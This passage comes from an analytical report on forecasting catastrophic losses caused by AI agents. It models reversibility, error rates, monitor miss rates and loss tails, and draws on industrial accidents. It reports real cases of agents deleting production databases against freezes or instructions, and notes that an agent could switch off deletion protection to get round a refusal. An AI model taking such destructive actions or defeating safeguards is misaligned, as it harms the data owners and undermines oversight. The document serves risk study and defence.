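With soft deletion, *u* depends largely on how quickly someone notices. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of the reports that contained this information, and later in another 10 percent. In most of these cases, a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion would probably have been long enough. It would be less useful if an agent deleted something on Friday evening and nobody looked until Monday. Late discovery is more likely with unattended agents, since the person who would have noticed may be asleep or away.

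The delay gives no protection if the agent can also empty the storage area that holds deleted data. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2024) addresses the same problem with attackers who destroy backups before demanding a ransom. It recommends that no customer account, human or machine, should be able to delete from that area. Any exceptional deletion should need approval through a separate channel, such as one the customer and the backup provider have arranged beforehand. It also recommends an alert for every large deletion, because the delay helps only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends.

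An agent trying to finish a task is less determined than such an attacker, but it may hold the same credentials, so NCSC's advice transfers fairly well. NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number, so that an attacker can't push out the good copies by making many corrupted ones. An agent stuck in a loop could do the same by accident. NCSC also advises owners to test regularly that they can restore from backups. The Swedish television season described earlier shows why, since its backup failed regardless of who deleted the files.

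Amazon's database service offers several of these protections, but some depend on choices made at the moment of deletion. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that whoever deletes a database can keep or discard its automatic backups. Manual snapshots survive either way, as do automatic backups that the customer has copied to another region. A setting called deletion protection blocks deletion altogether. It is on by default for databases created through the website, but a single command can turn it off. The setting will stop a careless deletion, but it may not stop an agent that tries to get around the refusal and has permission to change the setting.

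The website also asks the user to type "delete me", a step that does not appear in the command-line examples. Agents usually work through commands, so they may never encounter this check, which was designed for people. If a deletion goes through, AWS advises customers to contact support immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. This may explain why AWS could still help DataTalks.Club, but recovery isn't guaranteed, so companies should not rely on it.

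### When restoration causes further loss

Restoring an old copy can destroy work done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. Restoring the whole file erased the later changes in all eight trials. A procedure that compared the versions kept those changes in the four trials where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits affected the same line, and the procedure left the file as it was for a person to sort out.

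They found the same problem in a database. Deleting a table that the agent had created by mistake returned the database to its original state, but also erased a row someone had added in the meantime. So even with a perfect backup, an owner who discovers an agent's damage after a month has to accept the damage, lose a month of work, or separate the two by hand.

Rolling back an agent doesn't undo its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a developer can return to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the outside world. If an agent pays an invoice and its developer then restores the agent to the moment before the payment, the money is still gone, but the agent has no memory of sending it and could pay the invoice again.

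Restoring a system to an earlier state does not undo a leak. The owner can delete a public file or replace a stolen password, but cannot make people forget what they read or delete the copies they kept. A company could protect its databases perfectly against deletion and still be unable to undo the leak if an agent published its customers' medical records. Leaks of secrets made up about 17 percent of the harmful operations in the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied.

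In the same collection, among cases where the report said whether the owner could recover, 40 percent involved some permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to fix. Forty percent is probably too high an estimate for *u*, because people seldom report a file they restored in a minute. The figure also comes from agents working on users' own computers, where backups are often missing. A large company's servers may be better protected, though the three database accidents show that this can't be assumed.

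### Who can take money back

Payments differ from files because a record of the earlier state nearly always survives. The bank's ledger shows what each account held before a transfer, and an agent with permission to make payments can't normally erase that ledger. But to reverse a payment, someone has to recover the money from a recipient who may have spent it or may refuse to return it.

The table describes typical US rules. Other countries and individual contracts differ.

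| Type of payment | Who can reverse it | Time limit | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The seller, by refund, or the card issuer after a dispute | Often about 120 days for a dispute | Usually the seller, if the dispute succeeds |
| Bank transfer through the automated clearing house | The sender's bank, for errors such as a duplicate or a wrong amount | Five banking days | The sender, if the money has gone |
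| Bank wire | The recipient, or a court | No right to cancel once the recipient's bank accepts it | The sender, unless the recipient returns the money |
| Securities trade | The exchange, if the price was clearly wrong | Usually a request within 30 minutes | Otherwise the trader, who must trade back at the current price |
| Cryptocurrency | Normally only the recipient | None | The sender |

Card payments offer the most protection, but dispute rules deal mainly with fraud, billing errors and sellers who fail to deliver. A user who gave an agent a card and asked it to shop may find it hard to argue that a purchase was unauthorized. If the seller delivered what the agent ordered, the user may have to rely on the seller's returns policy.

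Bank wires are much harder to reverse, and the sums can be very large. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and sent nearly $900 million. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a court at first allowed them to keep it. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022. Human employees made the error, but an agent could make the same kind of error, and the amount was close to the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. The money proved recoverable only two years after the payment, so it may take years to learn whether such a payment counts in *u*.

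In securities trading, prices can move before anyone corrects a mistake. US share trades normally settle one business day later, but a trader can't back out of a trade in the meantime. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Exchanges cancelled trades in only a few of the affected stocks. The losses show how much an automated system can lose when it trades faster than people can react, although the software was not an AI agent.

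Nobody could reverse the transfer by the bot that emptied its wallet, because cryptocurrency goes from sender to recipient without passing through a bank or exchange. Some companies that issue digital currencies can still freeze them, and an exchange may be able to hold funds that reach an account it controls, but neither measure helps if the recipient has already moved the money elsewhere.

Some agent systems prepare a compensating action, a second step that offsets the first, such as cancelling a booking. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which plans these steps in advance and runs them in reverse order if a task fails. This works for a hotel room with free cancellation, but it can't make a stranger return a payment. For such transfers, a low balance or a spending limit does more to contain the loss.

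### Why physical damage has no rollback

Nobody can save a copy of a person's body before an accident and restore it afterward. Treatment may heal an injury, and insurance may pay for it, but only after the harm has happened. Many materials can't be restored either. Cooling a vaccine that has become too warm doesn't make it usable again, and reversing the mixing steps doesn't separate a badly mixed batch of chemicals. Equipment is easier to replace, but a utility may wait more than a year for a large power transformer.

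A software error can have physical consequences even if engineers can reverse the change. In September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian telephone company Optus stopped many emergency calls from connecting. James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed over almost 14 hours, and that an independent review found at least 10 mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia. He links the outage to two deaths. Chisholm, speaking for the Australian government in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, gives figures of three deaths and more than 600 failed calls.

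People made those mistakes, not an agent, but the case is relevant because Optus restored its service completely and this did not help the callers who had needed an ambulance. An incident database that recorded only whether the system was restored would list this outage as recoverable. For hospitals, power grids and emergency services, the answer to the fourth question can therefore determine *u* by itself.

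Because physical harm usually can't be reversed, engineers try to block it before it happens, using devices such as interlocks, which prevent a machine from acting unless a safety condition holds. For example, a switch on a robot's safety gate can cut power to the motors when someone opens the gate. In the formula, an interlock lowers the miss rate *m* and leaves *u* unchanged.

An interlock protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't switch it off. A speed limit stored in a settings file is weak protection if the agent can edit the file. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, for example, relied on software for protections that the earlier Therac-20 also had in hardware. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. The Therac-20 contained one of the same software faults, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses.

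There is little direct evidence about accidents with language-model agents that control robots or industrial equipment. Some experiments have tested whether a person can trick a language model into ordering a robot to make dangerous movements, but those results concern attacks rather than accidents. The accidents with physical machines in the Agent Incident Registry did not involve generative AI.

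The lack of recorded injuries could mean that such agents are careful, that interlocks work, or that few of these agents control dangerous machines. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without data on how much the agents have operated. A forecast for an agent in a factory or a hospital should not use a value of *u* estimated from database accidents. For actions that could injure someone, it is safer to set *u* close to 1 and ask what independent barrier would stop the action.

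| Question | Software | Money | Physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a record of the earlier state exist? | Only if a person or system made a copy | Yes, in the ledger | Records may exist, but they can't restore a body or spoiled material |
| Can the agent destroy it too? | Often, if one credential covers both the data and the backups | Rarely, but the recipient can keep or spend the money | The harmful action destroys the earlier state itself |
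| How long does restoration take? | Minutes to days with a working backup; leaked data can't be recalled | Days to months for a dispute, years in court, and possibly never for cryptocurrency | Weeks to more than a year for equipment; some injuries never heal |
| What harm occurs in the meantime? | Interrupted services and lost work, including harm to people who depend on the system | Missed payments and losses from price changes | Injury, death and stopped production |

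## Calculating accident numbers from error rates and scale

A low error rate can still produce many accidents if agents work often enough. To estimate how many, a forecaster needs a value for every factor in *N = E × a × m × u × s*, including those without a good public measurement. In the illustrative example below, only the miss rate comes from data.

### A worked forecast

Suppose agents run 100 million sessions a month, and one in 10,000 includes a destructive attempt. That makes 10,000 attempts a month. Anthropic measured a 17 percent miss rate for its action classifier. If the checks miss the same share of these attempts, 1,700 go through. If 5 percent of those cause irreversible damage, there are 85 unrecoverable losses a month, or 1,020 a year.

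Now suppose that better training cuts the attempt rate tenfold while the number of sessions grows thirtyfold. Agents also work unattended for longer, so people discover the damage later and the unrecoverable share doubles.

| | Starting point | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a month | 100 million | 3 billion |
| Sessions with a destructive attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Destructive attempts a month | 10,000 | 30,000 |
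| Share missed by checks | 17% | 17% |
| Completed destructive actions a month | 1,700 | 5,100 |
| Share unrecoverable | 5% | 10% |
| Unrecoverable losses a month | 85 | 510 |

The number of losses rises sixfold even though the chance that a session ends in an unrecoverable loss falls from 0.85 to 0.17 in a million. An individual user would be right to think that agents had improved. The attempt rate would have to fall sixtyfold to hold the total at 85.

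*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a much stricter standard, a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent service that caused one catastrophe per billion sessions would still cause three a month at the later scale. The paper also leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent.

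### How risk accumulates within a session

A rate per session depends on how long the sessions are. If every action has the same chance *p* of being a destructive attempt, and the actions are independent, the chance that a session of *n* actions contains no attempt is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, a session of 100 actions has a 1 percent chance of at least one destructive attempt. For 1,000 actions the chance is 9.5 percent, and for 10,000 it is 63 percent. If the checks miss 17 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through in 1,000 actions is about 1.7 percent.

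A rate of one in 10,000 actions is much higher than the worked forecast's rate of one in 10,000 sessions. If those sessions averaged 200 actions, the forecast would imply about one attempt in 2 million actions.

The formula also assumes that all sessions are equally risky. Suppose instead that 99 percent of them carry no risk and the rest have a 1 in 100 chance of an attempt per action. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but about 1 percent of sessions with 1,000 actions would include an attempt, instead of 9.5 percent. Each of those sessions would include about ten attempts. The total number of attempts is the same, but a company could prevent nearly all of them by finding out what makes a few sessions dangerous.

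### Does the risk per action stay constant?

Assuming a constant error rate is reasonable when the actions are similar, the agent's permissions don't change, and earlier actions don't affect later ones. These conditions nearly hold when an agent renames thousands of files one at a time, but not when compaction removes an instruction during a long session.

More data exist on a related question, how often agents fail to complete tasks of different lengths. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) used METR's results to propose that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that human time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount *h*, the agent's half-life, so the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−t/h). An agent with a half-life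 of one hour would complete 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of two-hour tasks.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The formula for accumulation uses the same reasoning. Ord's explanation implies that if an agent completes tasks of a certain length half the time, it can reach 80 percent success only on tasks about a third as long, and 99 percent only on tasks about a seventieth as long.

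The measured gap is somewhat wider. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own analysis, found that the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50 percent of the time. METR had too little data to measure task lengths with confidence for very high success rates, such as 95 percent.

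Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter *k*. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. This suggests that an agent that gets through the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

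However, the failure rate can appear to fall in the data even if it doesn't fall in any single task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50 percent chance of failure in each hour, and the other half are easy, with a 10 percent chance. Agents would complete 70 percent of one-hour tasks, 53 percent of two-hour tasks and 43 percent of three-hour tasks. The failure rate would seem to fall from 30 percent in the first hour to 24 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third, only because the tasks that haven't yet failed are mostly easy ones.

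Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot rule out a rate that rises within each task, no matter how precisely researchers measure them. He proposes running the same task twice. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the success rate on two-hour tasks, even when tasks differ in difficulty. In the example above, both figures are 53 percent. If the rate rises within tasks, two runs of a one-hour task will both succeed more often than a single run of a two-hour task will.

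When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model in his main analyses showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For all five leading models in METR's older dataset, runs from different batches suggested that the rate was neither constant nor falling. The newer dataset gave the same result for three of the five leading models he could test this way. But when he used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, he found this result for none of the ten leading models in the newer dataset.

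Zhao's test assumes, among other things, that long tasks are not inherently harder per minute than short ones. If they are, an agent's failure rate could appear to rise within a task when it does not. Settling the question would require running the same task at several lengths.

The choice of *k* matters when a forecaster extrapolates from short sessions to long ones. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of a destructive attempt in its first 100 actions.

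| Assumed shape | Chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|
| *k* = 0.6, near Ord's reading of Hamilton's results | 4% |
| *k* = 1, a constant rate | 10% |
| *k* = 2, near Zhao's typical estimates for leading models | 63% |

These estimates of *k* concern failed tasks, most of which destroy nothing. They show how much the assumption matters, but not the right value of *k* for destructive attempts. A company that plans to run agents for 1,000 actions should therefore measure destructive attempts in sessions of that length if it can.

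### What a record without accidents can prove

Some events are so rare that researchers have not yet seen one and cannot measure the rate directly. If the true rate is *p* per session, the chance of seeing no event in *N* independent sessions is about *e*^(−pN), which falls to 5 percent when *pN* is about 3. If *N* sessions pass without an event, researchers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*N*.

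A billion sessions without an event would put an upper limit of 3 per billion on the rate. That would still allow 90 events in the next 30 billion sessions, which would take ten months at the later scale in the worked forecast. Ninety is the upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, does the same calculation for self-driving cars. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. At the US rate, about 3 deaths would be expected over that distance, as the rule predicts. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion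 miles, which would take about 400 years.

A reply on an engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepted the calculation but questioned the size of the fleet. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would take 14 years to cover 8.8 billion miles.

Agents can build up experience much faster than cars. At 100 million sessions a month, they would reach a billion in ten months. Confirming that those sessions were free of accidents is harder, because a deletion that nobody notices looks like a success. The record may also be weak evidence of how the next model will behave.

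The sessions also have to be independent. Suppose the danger is a faulty model update that makes thousands of agents fail in the same way. A billion sessions spread over 20 updates would provide only 20 tests of that danger. If none of the updates had failed, the chance of failure per update could still be as high as 14 percent.

### From many losses to one very large loss

The worked forecast gives the number of unrecoverable losses but not their size. To estimate *s*, the share above the severity threshold, a forecaster can assume that large losses follow a power law. For losses above $10,000, the share larger than *x* dollars is then:

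**(10,000 / x)^α**

The exponent *α* determines how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. Losses ten times as large are ten times as rare if the exponent is 1, but only about five times as rare if it is 0.7. The billion-dollar threshold is five tenfold steps above $10,000, so a small difference in the exponent greatly changes how rare billion-dollar losses are.

If all 1,020 losses a year exceed $10,000, an exponent of 1 gives an expected 0.01 losses a year above $1 billion, or about one a century. An exponent of 0.7 gives 0.32 a year, or about one every three years. Many real losses would be smaller than $10,000, such as the loss of a professor's lecture notes. If only a tenth of the losses exceeded $10,000, both expected numbers would be a tenth as large.

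There is too little data on agent accidents to estimate the exponent directly, but other fields offer comparisons. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews studies of operational losses, which banks suffer through failed processes, human errors and faulty systems. The exponents for eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two clearly so. For cyber losses, the review gives exponents of 0.6 to 0.7.

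*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found exponents mostly below 1 for financial losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated 0.7 ± 0.1, but for identities stolen per event rather than dollars lost. *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019) found a higher value for operational losses, with an average fit that corresponds to an exponent of about 1.6.

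| Exponent | Comparison | Losses above $1 billion a year, starting point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Low end for cyber losses | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.7 | High end for cyber losses, low end for operational losses in Chen and Wang's review | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | Within the range for operational losses | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | High end for operational losses in the same review | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 1.6 | The 2019 study of operational losses | 0.00001 | 0.00006 |

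The absence of a billion-dollar accident so far does little to narrow this range, because a year without one is likely whether the expected number is 0.32 a year (a 72 percent chance) or 0.01 (a 99 percent chance).

A power law may also be the wrong curve. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which estimates the cost of security breaches, uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, and acknowledges that this understates the extreme tail. Two curves can agree on ordinary losses and still differ enormously on extreme ones. With a power law of exponent 1, half of the losses exceed $20,000 and 5 percent exceed $200,000. A log-normal curve can match both figures, but the power law predicts a billion-dollar loss once in a century, while the log-normal predicts one less than once in a billion years.

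Exponents of 1 or less also make the theoretical average loss infinite. In practice, the average of the recorded losses keeps jumping as larger ones arrive, and the few largest make up most of the total. Real losses are finite, so the power law must stop somewhere. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that no dataset can prove that the average is infinite, and that modelers can cut off the tail or make it thinner. But the average then depends on where they do so. At an exponent of 0.7, limiting every loss to $1 billion gives an average of about $1 million, while a limit of $100 billion gives about $4 million. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can mislead.

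An agent can't destroy more than it can reach, so that limit is a natural place to cut off the tail. But a forecaster who uses an exponent from cyber losses should avoid counting the limit twice. Maillart and Sornette explain their exponent partly by the sizes of organizations, because larger ones can lose more in a single event. The exponent therefore already reflects how small most organizations are. If large organizations kept agents away from their most valuable systems, the exponent would overstate the danger from agents.

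With enough records of agent losses, researchers could estimate the exponent directly. A standard method, the Hill estimator, uses the logarithms of the largest losses. If it gave 0.85 from 50 large losses, the 95 percent range would run from about 0.6 to 1.1. In the worked forecast, the number of billion-dollar losses a year would then range from 0.9 at the lowest exponent to 0.004 at the highest. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1 to 5 percent of losses, so a sample of 50 would require at least 1,000 recorded losses. The estimate still would not cover the other part of the threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, because financial exponents don't describe injuries.

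### When the factors rise together

The worked forecast used one average for each factor, which can badly understate the total if the same sessions are risky in several ways. In the following invented example, a tenth of the sessions are difficult. In those sessions, agents attempt destructive actions more often, the checks miss more of them, and the damage is harder to reverse. The averages across all sessions are the same as in the worked forecast.

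| | Ordinary sessions | Difficult sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a month | 90 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Attempts per 10,000 sessions | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Share missed by checks | 12% | 62% | 17% on average |
| Share unrecoverable | 3% | 23% | 5% on average |
| Unrecoverable losses a month | 16 | 784 | 800 |

The total is 800 a month instead of 85, and nearly all of it comes from the difficult sessions. The checks miss about 40 percent of the attempts, not 17 percent.

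Better supervision of difficult work would lower the total instead. If the checks missed only 2 percent of attempts in difficult sessions and about 19 percent in ordinary ones, the average miss rate would still be 17 percent, but the total would fall to about 50.

Losses can also depend on one another. If one faulty update caused all 1,020 of a year's losses, and they averaged a little over $980,000, that single incident would exceed $1 billion. A power law for separate losses does not account for such incidents. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) argues that the main danger for cyber insurers is a single event that causes losses at many companies. Its data, drawn from insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, include more than 150 small events with several victims but only 4 large ones. It assumes that small and large events follow the same distribution, which is hard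 to test with so few large events.

### Which inputs are measured and which are guesses

| Factor | Value in the example | Basis | Effect of another value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100 million sessions a month | Guess, though vendors could count sessions | Losses rise or fall in proportion |
| Rate of destructive attempts | 1 in 10,000 sessions | Guess | Losses rise or fall in proportion |
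| Share missed by checks | 17% | Measured on 52 actions at one company | 45 to 150 losses a month within the statistical range of 9 to 30%; 405 at the 81% found in borderline cases |
| Share unrecoverable | 5% | Guess | 680 losses a month at 40%, the share in public reports that described recovery |
| Share above the threshold | From the power law | Borrowed from cyber and operational losses | From 1 to 0.00001 billion-dollar losses a year |

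The attempt rate is a guess because neither incident collections, such as the registry by Kumar and colleagues, nor the laboratory tests described earlier can supply it.

Uncertainty grows when a forecaster multiplies several uncertain numbers. Suppose the attempt rate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the miss rate by a factor of three, and the unrecoverable share by a factor of five. If these errors are independent, the estimate of 85 losses a month could plausibly range from about 4 to 1,700. The average over that range would be roughly 280, more than three times the central estimate, because multiplying the estimate by a given factor adds more losses than dividing by it removes.

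The comparison between the two scenarios is more reliable than either total. The sixfold rise depends only on the changes in the attempt rate, the number of sessions and the unrecoverable share, so it would be the same whether the original attempt rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. A company that keeps consistent records can estimate these changes in its own service even if it has no good estimate of *s*.

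## Testing whether small accidents prevent large ones

The worked forecast leaves out how people respond to accidents. They usually try to stop the same thing from happening again, which is a good reason to hope that agents will never cause a catastrophe. The optimistic argument has four steps:

1. Agents' small failures are frequent and easy to notice.
2. They cost enough that victims and vendors look for the causes and fix them.
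3. Large failures would have the same causes, so the same fixes prevent them.
4. The fixes arrive before agents control anything whose failure would be catastrophic.

If all four steps hold, each deleted database makes a billion-dollar loss less likely, but if the fixes stop only small failures, the expected number of catastrophes stays the same. Safety specialists have argued about the third step since the 1930s, mostly using evidence from factories.

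### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of 330 workplace accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle. Many concluded that reducing the common accidents at the bottom would reduce the rare ones at the top in proportion.

Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that nobody has been able to find the original data. Heinrich also changed what the ratio described from one edition of his book to the next. In the first edition, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were only "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. The fourth edition mentions a study of more than 5,000 cases. Manuele calculates that this would have required files on over 4,500 accidents that hurt nobody, and companies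 rarely kept such files. Heinrich also counted any injury reported to an insurer as "major", so most major injuries were neither fractures nor deaths.

A single ratio can't hold for every hazard. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who steps backward into an open hole on the tenth floor. By Heinrich's numbers, he would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

American insurance records are also evidence against the idea that severe accidents fall in proportion to minor ones. Between 1999 and 2003, the percentage drop in injury claims above $50,000 was only about a fifth of the drop in claims below $2,000.

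Other evidence partly supports Heinrich. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018) covers more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years. Workplaces with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death, and the link was weaker for milder incidents. Whether the results formed a triangle depended on the definition of severity. Minor incidents can therefore help predict which workplaces are dangerous, but the study doesn't show that preventing them prevents deaths, because a badly run workplace may have many of both for different reasons.

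Manuele allows an exception for accidents that involve a source of high energy, such as heavy vehicles or electricity. Frequent accidents of this kind may predict severe ones. For an agent, the closest equivalent to high energy is access to something valuable. Deleting a test table while holding credentials for production systems is an accident that could easily have been much worse, unlike deleting a file in a sealed sandbox.

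### Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows how a company can watch the wrong small accidents. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), workers restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. At one point, the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the real level was 158 feet. Liquid shot out of an old vent stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused financial losses of more than $1.5 billion.

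BP had judged the refinery's safety largely by its injury rate, which was very low. That rate mostly reflects events such as falls, and the standard American version leaves out deaths. Three people died at the site in 2004, yet managers increased bonuses there. Preventing falls is worthwhile but does nothing to stop a tower from overflowing.

Other small accidents did point to the explosion. The same stack had released flammable material eight times before. Three of these releases were not in any BP database. CSB's summary says nobody investigated any of the eight, although a later chapter reports two investigations. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range, and operators did not report it.

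The second step of the optimistic argument also failed at Texas City. Accidents had killed 23 people there in the previous 30 years, so the failures were visible and serious. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which would have burned off escaping gas safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. By the end of 2004, managers had completed only 33 percent of the actions required by investigations of earlier incidents. In its safety plan for 2005, BP warned that the site did not report every incident "in fear of consequences".

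After the explosion, CSB asked the oil industry for better measures of the danger. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes the resulting standard, published in 2010, which combines leading and lagging indicators. A leading indicator shows whether a safeguard is in working order, for instance whether an inspection took place on time. A lagging indicator counts past failures, such as leaks.

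Companies that run agents could use similar measures. Successfully restoring a backup in a test would be a leading indicator, and an attempted deletion in production would be a lagging one, even if a check stopped it. The total number of user complaints resembles BP's injury rate, because most complaints concern failures that could never become large accidents.

### Accidents that almost happened

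Aviation has a better record of learning from near misses, but its system for doing so began only after a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no regular way to pass the warning to other airlines.

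Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report such events to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. The reports can't be used to measure how often events happen, but crews can learn from another crew's mistake before anyone dies.

The public record on agents contains almost no near misses. Of the 92 failures without an adversary that Kumar and colleagues collected, 87 caused harm and only five did not. In Heinrich's triangle, harmless accidents are by far the largest group. Vendors see many more near misses in their logs of blocked actions. Anthropic has described a few from its own staff, but no shared system collects them.

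Reports of actual accidents often lack the details other companies need to learn from them. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt incidents for ROGUE-AI, found that reports seldom include the model's version, its instructions or the conversation before the harmful action. Twelve of their 108 replications never succeeded. Seven of those involved destructive actions or cloud operations, including versions of the deletions by Kiro and Terraform. The reports gave the harmful command but little about what led the agent to run it.

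People can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, people rated the manager of a space mission much more highly when the mission survived by luck than when it failed after the same decisions. In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm was possible. Those who knew that earlier drives in bad weather had ended without damage were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same information about the odds.

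A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect depends on how people see the near miss. People became bolder if they thought of it as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions if they thought of it as one that almost happened. In all three well-documented database deletions, the owner recovered the data, but two companies did so only because a host had a copy they didn't know about. That is a more useful and accurate conclusion to draw than that deleted databases come back.

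A whole organization can become bolder in this way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. After several earlier shuttle flights, engineers had found that the rubber seals in the booster rockets were damaged, which the design did not allow for. Each shuttle had returned safely, so engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On a cold morning that January, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan argued that most of the people involved were following the organization's normal procedures.

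The high liquid levels at Texas City fit this pattern, and some habits of agent users may too. A developer who starts in bypass mode and loses nothing for six months has some evidence that serious errors are rare in her work, but almost none about how bad the first one will be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes a similar argument about AI risk in general in *Claude Opus 4.8*, writing that capabilities are improving faster than the techniques for keeping models aligned with their developers' intentions, and that the lack of a disaster only modestly offsets the rise in risk. This is his opinion, not a measurement, but it agrees with the earlier calculation that a year without a billion-dollar accident proves little.

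### What companies changed after their accidents

Within days of the loss of Jason Lemkin's database, Replit's chief executive announced that the company was automatically separating development and production databases and working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These changes addressed two weaknesses, the shared database and the lack of any way to enforce a freeze.

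But Replit could protect only its own customers. Nine months later, the PocketOS agent confused staging with production on another company's service, using a token that worked for both. Like United in 1974, Replit had fixed the problem for itself, but nothing required other companies to check for the same weakness, even though news outlets had covered the accident widely.

Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion was stronger because it didn't depend on the agent's behavior. Kaya and colleagues point out that instructions failed to stop the agent in all three database cases, and that a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. Railway's 48-hour delay gives customers such a layer by default.

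The record for Cursor is less clear. Fixing the planning-mode bug that its staff reportedly acknowledged in December 2025 would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which resulted from a different weakness. Cursor has since made automatic review the default for new users, though it is unclear whether the deletion prompted this.

A company can fix a weakness without agreeing that AI was to blame. Amazon described the Kiro interruption as user error but said it had added safeguards, including a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production. Alexey Grigorev, who accepted the blame for the DataTalks.Club deletion, turned on deletion protection and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. His changes protect only that platform, so anyone else who gives an agent the same access has to read his account and make the same changes.

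### Whether models and fixes prevent a repeat

ROGUE-AI tests learning more directly. In 23 replications, only older or weaker models repeated the harm, which suggests some improvement, but current models still repeated it in 57 others.

Wang and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 replications. It caused harm in 12 percent of incident sessions, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five earlier models on the same cases. It did no harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had repeated the accident. In one of these, an agent copies files that are empty placeholders for data stored in Apple's iCloud, then deletes the originals.

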